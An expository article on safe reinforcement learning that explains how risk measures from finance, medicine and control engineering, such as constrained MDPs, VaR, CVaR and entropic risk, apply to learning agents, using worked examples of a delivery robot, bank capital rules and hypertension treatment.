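# Risk-management methods from finance, medicine and control engineering in safe reinforcement learning

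## What safe reinforcement learning is and what it borrows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the harm such a program does, while it learns and once it is in use. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe how the literature grew from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years.

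Many of the methods used in safe reinforcement learning are older than the field. Researchers have adopted finance's risk measures for rare losses, medicine's methods for judging treatments, and the safety guarantees of control engineering, the discipline that designs the controllers of aircraft and chemical plants. These methods rely on assumptions that hold in their original fields, but it is often less clear that those assumptions hold for a program that keeps changing its own behaviour.

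### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along city pavements. Its state at any moment consists of its position, speed, battery charge, and the people and obstacles its sensors detect. The robot chooses an action, such as turning, braking or waiting. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, such as ten points for a delivered parcel minus a small penalty for each minute the delivery takes. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network.

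One trip from depot to doorstep is an episode, and the total reward collected over it is the return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ a little below one. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average over all the chance events the robot might meet, such as traffic, bad weather or a child running after a ball. The robot therefore has to consider more than the next reward. For example, it loses points by waiting at a crossing but earns them back later. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that an effective agent weighs the value of an action, meaning the reward it can expect from there onwards.

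The robot can learn online, from the results of its own driving, or from a fixed log of earlier trips that human operators or an older controller drove. Researchers call the policy that produced such a log the behaviour policy. Online, the robot can learn what an untried action does by taking it, but doing so could cause harm. Learning from a log avoids that risk, but the log contains no evidence about actions that the operators or controller never took.

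### Why a good average can hide a disaster

Suppose the robot has two routes. The pavement earns 8 points every time. A short cut through a busy car park earns 10, but on one trip in a thousand the robot hits somebody, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points set by the designer. The short cut is then worth about 9 points on average, so a robot that maximises expected return will take it. A fleet of these robots making 500 trips a day will injure someone every other day on average, even though each robot is optimising its objective correctly.

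Raising the collision penalty above roughly 2,000 points would reverse the robot's choice in this example, but the designer needs to know the collision rate to pick that figure, and the robot has to estimate the rate from very few collisions. After 500 trips through the car park, there is still a 60% chance that it has had none. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that an agent may still choose a collision if the penalty is badly scaled or if enough reward lies beyond it. In medicine, Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, concludes that hard clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can trade them off against other rewards.

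Most of safe reinforcement learning falls between optimising for the average outcome and planning for the worst conceivable one. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) uses a self-driving car to show the problem with both extremes. A passenger would not be happy to hear that the car avoids crashing on average, but a car whose only goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

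### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal answer is to keep harm and reward in separate accounts. A Markov decision process is the mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The constrained version, which goes back to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman, adds a cost c(s, a), never negative, and a budget d. A policy π produces episodes with return R = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) and total cost C = Σ c(sₜ, aₜ), and the problem becomes:

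maximise E[R] over all policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ d.

For the delivery robot, the cost might be 1 for every time step within half a metre of a pedestrian. Extra reward can no longer make up for cost beyond the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this formulation among the most popular of the seven they compare. One reason is that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so the same methods can estimate both.

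The budget limits only the mean cost across episodes, so individual episodes can exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, which is well within the budget even though one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. Because costs cannot be negative, a mean of at most 25 does give some protection. No more than a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and the worst tenth can average at most 250, but these bounds are weak protection for a robot moving among pedestrians.

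A small enough budget can also limit the probability of a violation. If the cost counts time steps in a forbidden state, the probability of entering such a state at all can never exceed the expected count. A budget of 0.01 therefore caps the chance of a violation at 1% per episode, while a budget of 25 provides no useful cap. But a budget as small as 0.01 forces excess caution. A robot that enters a forbidden area once in a thousand trips, but stays there for 200 steps, has an expected count of 0.2, which is twenty times the budget, although its chance of a violation is only 0.1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of violation as different problems, and presents a training method that accepts either.

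### The average, the tail and the single step

A safety method can limit harm on average over episodes, in the worst outcomes (the tail of the distribution), or at every step. Limiting the average is sensible where harm accumulates and evens out, as with tyre wear or the electricity bill, but not where every episode must stay within the limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a cumulative limit with an electric car, which must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. The car has to meet this limit on each trip, because one that meets it only on average will regularly run out of charge on the road.

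Tail protection concerns the worst share α of episodes, most often measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss within that share. Tetteh and Fleming measured it with α = 0.1 for policies trained by five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, where a small robot has to reach goals among many hazards. On the easiest task, three of the algorithms earned returns of about 25 with mean costs of 47 to 52, about double the budget of 25, and the costs in their worst tenth of episodes averaged 110 to 134. A fourth, constrained policy optimisation, met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but its return was only 2.9 and its worst tenth averaged 139, higher than for the three that exceeded the budget. Across all three navigation tasks, the average cost in the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

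Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints on navigation tasks, and in each the return collapsed before the tail cost came within budget. In one later test, a method that penalises tail cost had a mean cost of 20 but averaged 204 in the worst tenth of episodes, so practically all of its cost fell in those episodes. In simulated running under a speed limit, several methods, including ordinary ones with a lower internal budget, controlled the tail cost and kept the return. The proposed explanation is that the tail can be controlled only where the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. That seems plausible, but the methods succeeded only on running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, most results rest on three training runs, and each run's tail figure averages just ten episodes.

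Per-step protection requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ at every time t with probability one, for some fixed threshold ξ. It usually relies on a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes any that would lead out of the safe states. This is the strongest of the three protections and the most demanding, because it requires predicting what an action will do before the robot takes it. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety: guaranteed, satisfied with a stated probability, and only encouraged. They place the expected-cost budget in the last level.

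### Harm while learning and harm afterwards

A policy can be safe once trained and still have harmed people during training. Many algorithms enforce the budget by adding a penalty on cost, which rises while the measured average cost is above d and falls while it is below. The penalty reacts to violations that have already happened, so, as Bista notes, the policy may break the constraint while the penalty is still adjusting. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but can cause repeated accidents if the policy is trained on a real pavement. Wachi and colleagues name planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications where researchers require the limit to hold at every step of training.

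Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker property that is easier to obtain. If training starts from a safe policy and every update uses enough trial runs, then with high probability the constraint violation stays within a fixed margin throughout training. The margin is the bias in the estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of runs grows. The constraint applies to a probability or an average, so single runs may still end in a collision. In their experiments, they trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. They acknowledge that the practical version of the method departs from some of the theorem's assumptions.

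Training in a simulator or on logged data avoids harm during learning, but the system may still cause harm after deployment because the world will differ from the simulator and the log. For example, pavements may fill with snow or with rental scooters that appear in no recorded trip. A robot that keeps learning after deployment risks causing harm both through the learning itself and through encountering unfamiliar conditions.

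### Three home fields

In finance, the loss is money. Gains on one position can offset losses on another, reserves can absorb the rest, and the firm that takes the risk usually bears most of the loss, though a large failure spreads to others. Market dynamics are unknown and change over time. The review *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025) reports that strategies tuned to one period often fail in a later one, and that strategies lose their profit as more traders adopt them. Experiments on past prices are inexpensive and harmless. A trader can also exit a position by selling, though a large sale pushes the price down.

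In medicine, one patient's recovery cannot offset a fatal dose given to another. The patient bears the harm from decisions the clinician makes. The dynamics are only partly known, and the records are systematically biased because the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that, as Zhao observes, the records only partly capture. Researchers cannot experiment freely with high-risk treatments, so most learning there relies on records, whereas an app that sends exercise reminders can randomise its messages every day. A hospital can halt a trial or let a doctor overrule a recommendation, but it cannot take back a drug already given.

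Control engineers worry about a physical system leaving the region in which it can operate, such as when a drone hits a wall or a reactor overheats. These failures harm the equipment and anyone nearby. Control engineers usually know more about their system in advance than practitioners in finance or medicine do. According to Brunke and colleagues, they typically assume that a model of the system is available and that the unknown part is either a parameter or a disturbance with a known bound. An engineer can use such a model to derive guarantees before the machine runs, and can also experiment on a test rig. Stopping is safe for some machines, such as the delivery robot, which can brake and stand still, but a drone that cuts its motors falls.

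### Measures, practices and a test for transfer

Safe reinforcement learning borrows both measures and practices from these fields. A measure is a number to optimise or cap, such as CVaR, while a practice is a procedure with people, limits and stopping rules. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) describes several practices from finance and business: a named person who answers for each type of risk, a committee where those people meet, and internal and external auditors who check the work independently.

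Risk measures are easier to borrow because they fit into a line of code, but they may be borrowed without the institutions that made them binding. Majumdar and Pavone, who want robots to use risk measures from finance, interpret the number as a deposit that an owner must set aside before the robot may operate. For this they have to invent a fictional Robot Certification Agency that collects the money. A CVaR term in a training objective has no such agency behind it, and no one is obliged to stop when it rises. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives some evidence that institutions matter. It links the large safety gains of nuclear power and aviation to institutionalised risk management with risk modelling at its core, though it calls the modelling only part of the explanation.

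To judge whether a risk measure or practice will transfer to reinforcement learning, we can identify the assumption that makes it work in its original field and check whether that assumption holds for the learning agent. For example, testing a trading strategy on past prices assumes that the strategy's own orders would not have changed those prices, which is nearly true for small orders in a busy market. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, Ma and Huang (2025) study agents that are trained on past prices and then trade live, where their orders do shift prices. They show how even a purchase of 100 Amazon shares raised the price slightly within a second.

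The delivery robot has the same problem, except that its log records pedestrians instead of prices. Those pedestrians were walking around a human courier, and they follow the same paths in every replay, however close the robot learns to pass them. Learning makes the mismatch worse, because as a new policy moves further from the behaviour policy, it spends more time in situations the log does not cover. An assumption that held when training began can therefore fail as a result of successful training.

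## Tail-risk measures from finance and their axioms

A bank that holds shares and loans has to decide how much money to keep in reserve for a bad fortnight. The average result is little help, so finance developed measures that depend only on the worst outcomes. Safe reinforcement learning has adopted two of them, value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR). Mathematicians have also worked out which properties a sensible measure of financial risk should have. Several of these properties are much harder to accept for injuries than for sums of money.

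### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let Z be the cost of an episode, which depends on chance, and let α be the tail fraction, such as 0.05 for the worst 5% of outcomes. VaR is the smallest cost that the agent exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }.

CVaR averages VaR over every tail fraction from zero up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ.

This is the average cost in the worst α share of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone show how far VaR and CVaR can disagree, using two options with the same three probabilities:

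| Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of the second option | 1 | 1.99 | 10,000,000,000 |

At α = 0.3, the first option has a VaR of 2, because its cost exceeds 2 with probability 0.2 but exceeds any lower threshold with probability at least 0.6. The same calculation gives 1.99 for the second option. VaR does not depend on how bad the worst fifth of outcomes is, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second option for a reduction of 0.01.

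CVaR averages over the worst 0.3 of the probability, which consists of the whole third outcome and a quarter of the second. The first option's CVaR is (0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.3, or about 2.67, and the second's is about 6.7 billion. Even the plain average ranks the two options correctly, at 1.8 against two billion, so VaR can do worse than using no tail measure at all.

Splitting the second outcome matters. *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of tail-risk measures by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), offers a more intuitive description of CVaR as the mean cost given that the cost reaches VaR. For the first option that shortcut gives 2.33 instead of 2.67, because it counts the second outcome in full. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, state the shortcut only for continuous distributions, and costs in reinforcement learning are often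 whole numbers of violations. An equivalent formula avoids the problem:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, Z − z)] / α }.

It also suits a learning algorithm, which can estimate the expectation from sampled episodes.

The same contrast appears in the delivery robot's choice between the pavement, which earns a certain 8 points, and the car park, which earns 10 but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a collision that loses 1,000. With loss defined as the negative of the points earned and α = 0.01, the car park's VaR is −10, better than the pavement's −8, because the probability of a collision is below α. Its CVaR is 90, because a tenth of the worst 1% of trips end in a collision. Minimising CVaR keeps the robot on the pavement for every α below 0.5, provided it knows the collision rate. A robot that estimated the car park's CVaR from 500 trips without a collision would get −10 for any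 α.

The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, also replaced VaR with CVaR, under the name expected shortfall, in its rules on the capital banks must hold against trading losses. The financial crisis of 2007–08 had exposed weaknesses in the older rules, and the committee wanted a measure that captured tail risk. Its *Internal models approach*, the chapter for banks that use their own risk models, sets α at 0.025. The switch makes little difference for normally distributed losses, for which VaR at α = 0.01 is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and expected shortfall at α = 0.025 is 2.34. The two measures differ more when extreme losses are more common than the normal distribution predicts.

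Perhaps few trading desks calculate their capital this way in practice. The others use a standard formula from the regulators. According to *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026), the latest revision of the trading rules will probably bring only a small increase in the use of banks' own models.

### The axioms and the deposit

VaR's second fault is that it can penalise diversification. Suppose each of two delivery robots has a 3% chance of a crash that costs $10,000, and the crashes are independent. At α = 0.05, each robot has a VaR of zero. Together they have a 5.9% chance of at least one crash, so their joint VaR is $10,000. An owner required to hold reserves equal to VaR could avoid doing so by placing each robot in a separate company. CVaR gives no such incentive, because it is $6,000 for each robot alone and $10,180 for the pair, less than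 the $12,000 sum.

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four axioms for measures of financial risk, one of which excludes this fault. A measure that satisfies all four is called coherent. Majumdar and Pavone first assume that every cost is an amount of money, then adopt the four axioms for robots and add two more.

Under that assumption, the fictional certification agency demands a deposit ρ(Z) that has to cover repairs, crashes, fuel and wear. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one would ask for the largest possible cost. The axioms restrict how an agency may set the deposit between those extremes.

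| Axiom | Formal statement | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more than another needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra charge of c adds exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | A joint deposit for two robots never exceeds two separate ones |
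| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Robots that fail together get no discount |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Equal odds mean equal deposits, whichever event causes the cost |

The first four rows are the 1999 axioms. The fifth matters for any fleet of robots that run the same neural network, since one snowfall may cause errors in all of them. If the two robots in the example always crashed on the same days, their joint CVaR would be the full $12,000. Bank regulators similarly worry that diversification will disappear in a crisis. The Basel Committee gives half the weight to the expected shortfall of the whole bank and half to the sum of the separate expected shortfalls for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit. The same rule would set the deposit for two independent robots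 at $11,090.

Expected cost, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms, while VaR fails only subadditivity. The measures that satisfy all six are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different tail fractions:

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) ν(dα), where the weights ν add up to one.

Finance researchers call these spectral risk measures, and robotics researchers often call them distortion risk measures. A designer who cares about both ordinary performance and disasters could, for example, put half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR at α = 0.05.

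Robotics researchers have often preferred a simpler formula, the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance. Majumdar and Pavone show that this formula can favour the worse controller. One controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse and sometimes better. Its mean is 2.5 and its variance is 1.25, for a total of 3.75. The second has a mean of 2.75 and a variance of 0.6875, for a total of 3.4375. A robot that minimises the total therefore chooses the second controller, because the variance term penalises low costs as well as high ones.

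This violates monotonicity, and it happens whenever the weight on the variance is above about 0.44. A delivery robot trained this way could learn to waste battery on easy trips so that they cost as much as hard ones. Mean-variance does satisfy translation invariance, because adding a constant to every cost leaves the variance unchanged, although Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the only axiom it satisfies.

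Control theorists have long used another measure, entropic risk:

ρ(Z) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γZ)], with γ > 0.

The exponential gives large costs more than proportional weight. Entropic risk is close to the mean when γ is near zero and approaches the worst case as γ becomes very large. It is monotone but not positively homogeneous. With γ = 1, the first option in the opening table has an entropic risk of 2.09, and doubling all its costs more than doubles the risk, to 4.66.

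Entropic risk's lack of positive homogeneity may be an advantage. Föllmer and Weber call positive homogeneity questionable even for finance, because it means that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any multiple of its size. A bank can easily sell a small holding but may be unable to sell one a thousand times as large. They therefore work mainly with convex risk measures, a wider class that includes entropic risk. Convexity still favours diversification, because the risk of a mixture of two positions never exceeds the weighted average of their separate risks.

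### Risk aversion as doubt about the model

Every coherent risk measure has a second form, which mathematicians call its dual:

ρ(Z) = max over p in 𝒫 of E_p[Z].

Here 𝒫 is a set of probability distributions over the outcomes, and E_p is the expected cost under p. Someone who minimises a coherent measure is therefore minimising expected cost as if an opponent chose the worst distribution in 𝒫. For CVaR, 𝒫 contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's original probability by more than 1/α.

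The first option in the opening table can serve as a check. With α = 0.3, the opponent may multiply each probability by up to 3.33. To do the most damage, it raises the probability of cost 3 from 0.2 to 0.667 and gives the remaining 0.333 to cost 2. The expected cost is then 0.667 × 3 + 0.333 × 2, which is again 2.67.

A designer may thus use CVaR for either of two reasons. They may trust the model's probabilities and care especially about the tail, or they may care only about the average and suspect that the model understates the probability of bad outcomes by a factor of up to 1/α. For the delivery robot, CVaR at α = 0.5 doubles the collision rate used in the calculation to two in a thousand. At that rate the two routes tie, as they also do when the designer doubles the penalty.

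The guarantee covers only errors in the probabilities of modelled outcomes, because the opponent can reweight those outcomes but cannot add new ones. If the robot's simulator contains no rental scooters, a collision with a scooter has zero probability in every distribution in 𝒫, whatever the value of α. Entropic risk has a similar limitation. Its opponent may choose any distribution over the modelled outcomes, subject to a penalty that grows with the distance from the original distribution.

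Regulators deal with uncertain probabilities partly by specifying which data banks must use. The Basel Committee requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to the twelve-month period in which their current portfolio would have lost the most, using data that go back to at least 2007.

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) applies the dual form to simulated robots. The agent learns in one training environment. For each recorded step, it generates five altered versions of what happened next by stretching or shrinking the observed change of state by random percentages. It then estimates the long-run cost of each version and gives the worse ones more weight. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to training against the worst distribution over models in a certain set, so the agent doesn't have to search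 for that distribution, which would be computationally demanding.

On five balancing, walking and running tasks whose physics differed from the training environment, the trained policies kept within the cost budget in 80% of cases, against 51% for the same algorithm trained without the altered versions. Average cost fell by about half and reward rose by 8%. However, a version that weighted the five alterations equally, with no risk aversion, reached 74%. Most of the improvement in safety therefore came from training on varied dynamics, and the risk measure added six points. The method also depends on the designer's choice of alterations.

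### When the cost is not money

Roboticists who borrow these measures often drop the monetary assumption. Akella and colleagues suggest, among other choices, defining the cost as the negative of the robot's distance from an obstacle, so the cost rises as the robot gets closer. Suppose that in the worst tenth of trips, half pass an obstacle with 30 centimetres to spare and half follow a path that overlaps it by 10 centimetres. The average clearance in the tail is 10 centimetres, so the plan satisfies the constraint CVaR ≤ 0 at α = 0.1, even though one trip in twenty ends in a collision.

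The constraint guarantees a collision probability of at most α, but within the tail, wide passes offset collisions. This makes sense for money, because the owner's savings on one trip can pay for damage on another, but extra clearance cannot repair damage.

Monotonicity is the easiest axiom to justify when costs are not monetary, since it requires only that less harm in every outcome never counts as more risk. Majumdar and Pavone think that translation invariance, positive homogeneity and law invariance should also hold for any robot, and they express doubts only about the two axioms on combining costs. Their example is a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target. The designer adds a cost for leaning to a cost for looking away. Subadditivity compares the risk of this sum with the risks of performing the two tasks separately, but the robot cannot separate them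 because it has only one body. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether to drop or replace both axioms for such tasks.

When one robot performs several tasks, subadditivity is still mathematically useful because, together with positive homogeneity, it makes the risk measure convex, though it can no longer be interpreted as a benefit of diversification. A second robot can finish a delivery if the first breaks down, but a humanoid that falls over fails at both its tasks. Combining tasks can also create new harm. A robot that safely climbs stairs and safely carries hot soup may scald somebody when it carries soup upstairs. Subadditivity does not rule this out, because it concerns the sum of two given costs, and neither includes the scalding.

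Translation invariance is more of a problem when people can be hurt. It implies that a guaranteed gain of c reduces the risk by exactly c, just as a fee paid in advance reduces the deposit an owner still has to find. With CVaR at α = 0.01, the delivery robot's short cut through the car park has a risk of 90 and the pavement has a risk of −8, so the robot stays on the pavement. If the company raises the reward for the short cut from 10 points to more than 108, the robot will drive through the car park again, even though the danger to pedestrians is unchanged. CVaR gives the collision a hundred times its ordinary weight, but a large enough reward can still offset it.

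Making the penalty for a death infinite does not solve this. Any policy with a tiny chance of killing someone would then have an infinite CVaR. Every route out of the depot would score the same, so the measure could no longer distinguish a reckless robot from a careful one.

Positive homogeneity is harmless when it describes a change of units, such as from dollars to cents, which is how Majumdar and Pavone interpret it. It is a stronger claim when the factor β is the number of victims, because an accident that kills a hundred people must then count as exactly a hundred times as bad as one that kills a single person with the same probability. A community that loses its children in a single school bus crash might reasonably judge the harm to be more than proportional to the number of deaths.

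### Harm to one patient and benefit to another

Medicine compares different kinds of harm using the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as one and a year with illness as less. In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) use this unit to train treatment policies for high blood pressure. Their reward subtracts 0.002 for the burden of each full dose of medication a patient takes in a year. At that rate, 500 years of taking one full dose count as much as one year of healthy life. This trade-off is defensible within one life because the person who takes the medication also benefits from avoiding a stroke.

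Law invariance becomes a problem when losses fall on different people. Suppose a hospital with a hundred patients can choose between two policies. Under the first, every patient has a 5% chance of losing ten years of life. Under the second, five patients with kidney disease lose ten years for certain and the other 95 lose nothing. The distribution of losses for a randomly drawn patient is the same, so every law-invariant measure gives both policies the same risk. This would be correct for the certification agency, because the owner pays the same claims in both cases, but a hospital that chose the second policy would be sacrificing people it could have identified beforehand.

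Applying the measure to each patient separately stops one patient's gain from offsetting another's loss, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the separate results. Chen and Marrero do this by requiring comparable outcomes only among similar patients. They argue that it might be neither clinically nor ethically desirable to equalise outcomes between a 45-year-old with mild hypertension and an 80-year-old with several illnesses.

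The algorithm sorts patients into three groups by risk of heart attack and stroke. In each group, it uses the patient with the highest expected return as a reference. It then penalises the gap between the two patients whose predicted outcome distributions differ most, and pulls predictions towards the reference if they lie too far from it.

The simulated patients represent about 16.7 million Americans aged 50 to 54. In the high-risk group, an ordinary algorithm that learned the full distribution of outcomes gave the best-placed patient 19.78 quality-adjusted life years and the worst-placed 17.06. With the new algorithm, the best-placed patient still got 19.78 and the worst-placed got 19.37. In the low-risk group, the new algorithm raised the worst-placed patient's figure from 29.75 to 31.82, again without lowering the best-placed patient's.

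These gains may partly be an artefact of the algorithm, which enforces similarity on its own predictions. When no smaller correction works, it blends a patient's predicted outcomes directly with those of the reference patient, which can narrow the predicted gap without improving anyone's health. Chen and Marrero acknowledge that estimation errors remain a practical problem and that the results depend on the simulator's assumptions. The experiment shows that a designer can put comparability into the training objective, but it gives much weaker evidence that real patients would benefit by two years.

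### Other ways to account for irreversible harm

Some researchers use risk measures that are not coherent. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) considers a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each fair bet and has to stop when the money runs out. The risk of interest is the probability of ruin within a given number of bets. A gambler with one dollar has a 75% chance of ruin within ten bets, while one with eleven dollars cannot be ruined in that time. Yet the variance of the final fortune is about 4.2 for the poorer gambler and 10 for the richer one, because ruin ends the game and limits how much the fortune can vary. A limit on variance would therefore favour the gambler who is more likely to be ruined.

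Di Castro and colleagues argue that VaR and CVaR are also misleading here, and fit a risk function to simulated data instead. The fitted curve is not convex, so it lies outside the coherent class. But their case against CVaR depends on what counts as the cost. If the cost is the loss from the starting fortune, the poor gambler can lose only one dollar and has the lower CVaR at α = 0.1 (1 against 5.3). If the cost is the negative of the final fortune, the ranking reverses, because the poor gambler ends the worst tenth of games with nothing and the rich one with $5.67 on average. The example is therefore stronger evidence against measuring risk relative to a person's starting point than against coherent measures. The same choice arises in medicine, where a frail patient has fewer years to lose than a healthy one.

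A limit on the probability of harm may be the better tool when the harm either happens or does not. Such a limit is a VaR constraint, because VaR_α(Z) ≤ 0 means the same as P(Z > 0) ≤ α. Majumdar and Pavone consider these limits suitable for yes-or-no events like collisions but unsuitable where the size of the loss varies. VaR ignores the size of a loss, but this does not matter if every loss in question is a death. The limit must then apply to the whole fleet or patient population, because a small probability per robot adds up over many robots.

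Majumdar and Pavone also suggest learning the risk measure from people, by finding the one that best explains how they behave in risky situations. A designer would then not have to choose α or a collision penalty. But the method learns only the preferences of whoever gives the demonstrations. A driver's behaviour shows how much risk the driver will accept to save time, but part of that risk falls on pedestrians, whose preferences the method doesn't learn.

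The most widely used alternative is to separate harm from reward, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Queeney and Benosman do this, applying one risk measure to the reward and another to the cost, with a budget on the cost. The designer can also set separate budgets for different harms, such as scratched paintwork and injured pedestrians.

A harm budget still implies a rate of exchange between harm and return, because loosening the budget usually allows a higher return. The size of that increase is the return given up to avoid the last unit of harm. With a penalty, the designer sets that rate and the optimiser determines how many people get hurt, whereas a budget lets a regulator or hospital set the permitted level of harm directly and see afterwards how much reward was lost.

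## Applying a risk measure over many decisions

A bank calculates its expected shortfall over a fixed horizon for the positions it holds that day, then does a new calculation for the next report. The axioms for risk measures suit this use well because they concern one uncertain loss assessed at one time. A delivery robot makes hundreds of decisions on a single trip, and after each one it has more information about how the trip will end. If it reassesses the risk each time with the same measure and the same α, it may abandon a plan it chose a minute earlier. It may also reject a plan today that it would accept in every situation it could face tomorrow.

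### Why averages split into steps and tails do not

An agent can work out an expected return one step at a time. The average over a whole trip equals the average of the averages from each possible next state, weighted by the probability of that state. If V(s) is the best expected return from state s onwards, then

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }.

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. An agent that starts at the last step and works backwards solves one small problem per state instead of comparing every plan for the whole trip. Many reinforcement learning algorithms solve the equation approximately from samples. The equation also implies that the best action depends only on the current state, and that the best plan today will still be the best plan tomorrow.

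CVaR has no such equation, as an example from Majumdar and Pavone shows. A robot follows a fixed plan, and after one step it is in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, the final cost is 20 with probability one third and −20 with probability two thirds, where a negative cost is a gain. In the second, the final cost is 1, −1 or −5 with equal probability. The owner accepts a plan if its CVaR at α = 2/3 is at most zero.

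In each situation, the worst two thirds of outcomes are the two highest costs. They average (20 − 20) / 2 = 0 in one and (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 in the other, so tomorrow the owner will accept the plan in either situation. Today there are six equally likely costs, and the worst two thirds are 20, 1, −1 and −5. Their average is 3.75, so the owner rejects the plan. The decisions differ because a gain of 20 from the same situation offsets the cost of 20 in tomorrow's calculation, while both gains of 20 fall outside the tail in today's, leaving only gains of 1 and 5 to offset it.

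A time-consistent measure rules this out. If it ranks one plan as no riskier than another in every situation tomorrow, it gives the same ranking today. CVaR fails this test when the owner compares the plan with staying in the depot, which costs nothing. It assigns the two equal risk in both of tomorrow's situations, but assigns the plan a higher risk today.

Inconsistent measures can even lead an agent to seek losses. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example with a limit on the variance of total cost. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second stage always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25. In an alternative plan, the second stage costs 20 if the first cost 0 and 10 if the first cost 10, so the total is always 20. With a variance limit below 25, the agent has to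 choose the alternative and waste 10 whenever the first stage costs 0.

The same problem arises in option hedging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) considers a trader who has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to purchase a share at a fixed price. The seller holds shares as protection and plans holdings for two periods to minimise CVaR. If the seller recalculates after one period with the same risk level, the holding that minimises CVaR differs from the planned one.

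Few measures avoid this. Chow and Pavone report that the expectation and the worst case are the only time-consistent coherent measures if the agent applies the same measure to the whole remaining cost at every stage. Entropic risk is also time consistent, but it is not coherent. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes it as the only risk measure that can be split into steps. This is compatible with Chow and Pavone's result because the expectation and the worst case are limits of entropic risk.

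### Static, nested and iterated measures

A designer can apply CVaR over many steps in three ways. In the table, cₜ is the undiscounted cost at step t.

| Measure | What the agent minimises | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Static | CVaR_α(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T), assessed once at the start | Time consistency, and policies that need only the current state |
| Nested | c₀ + CVaR_α(c₁ + CVaR_α(c₂ + …)) | A plain meaning for α |
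| Iterated | In every state, CVaR_α of the cost still to come | Optimality for both the static and the nested objective |

The names vary between papers. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, uses "iterated CVaR" for the nested measure.

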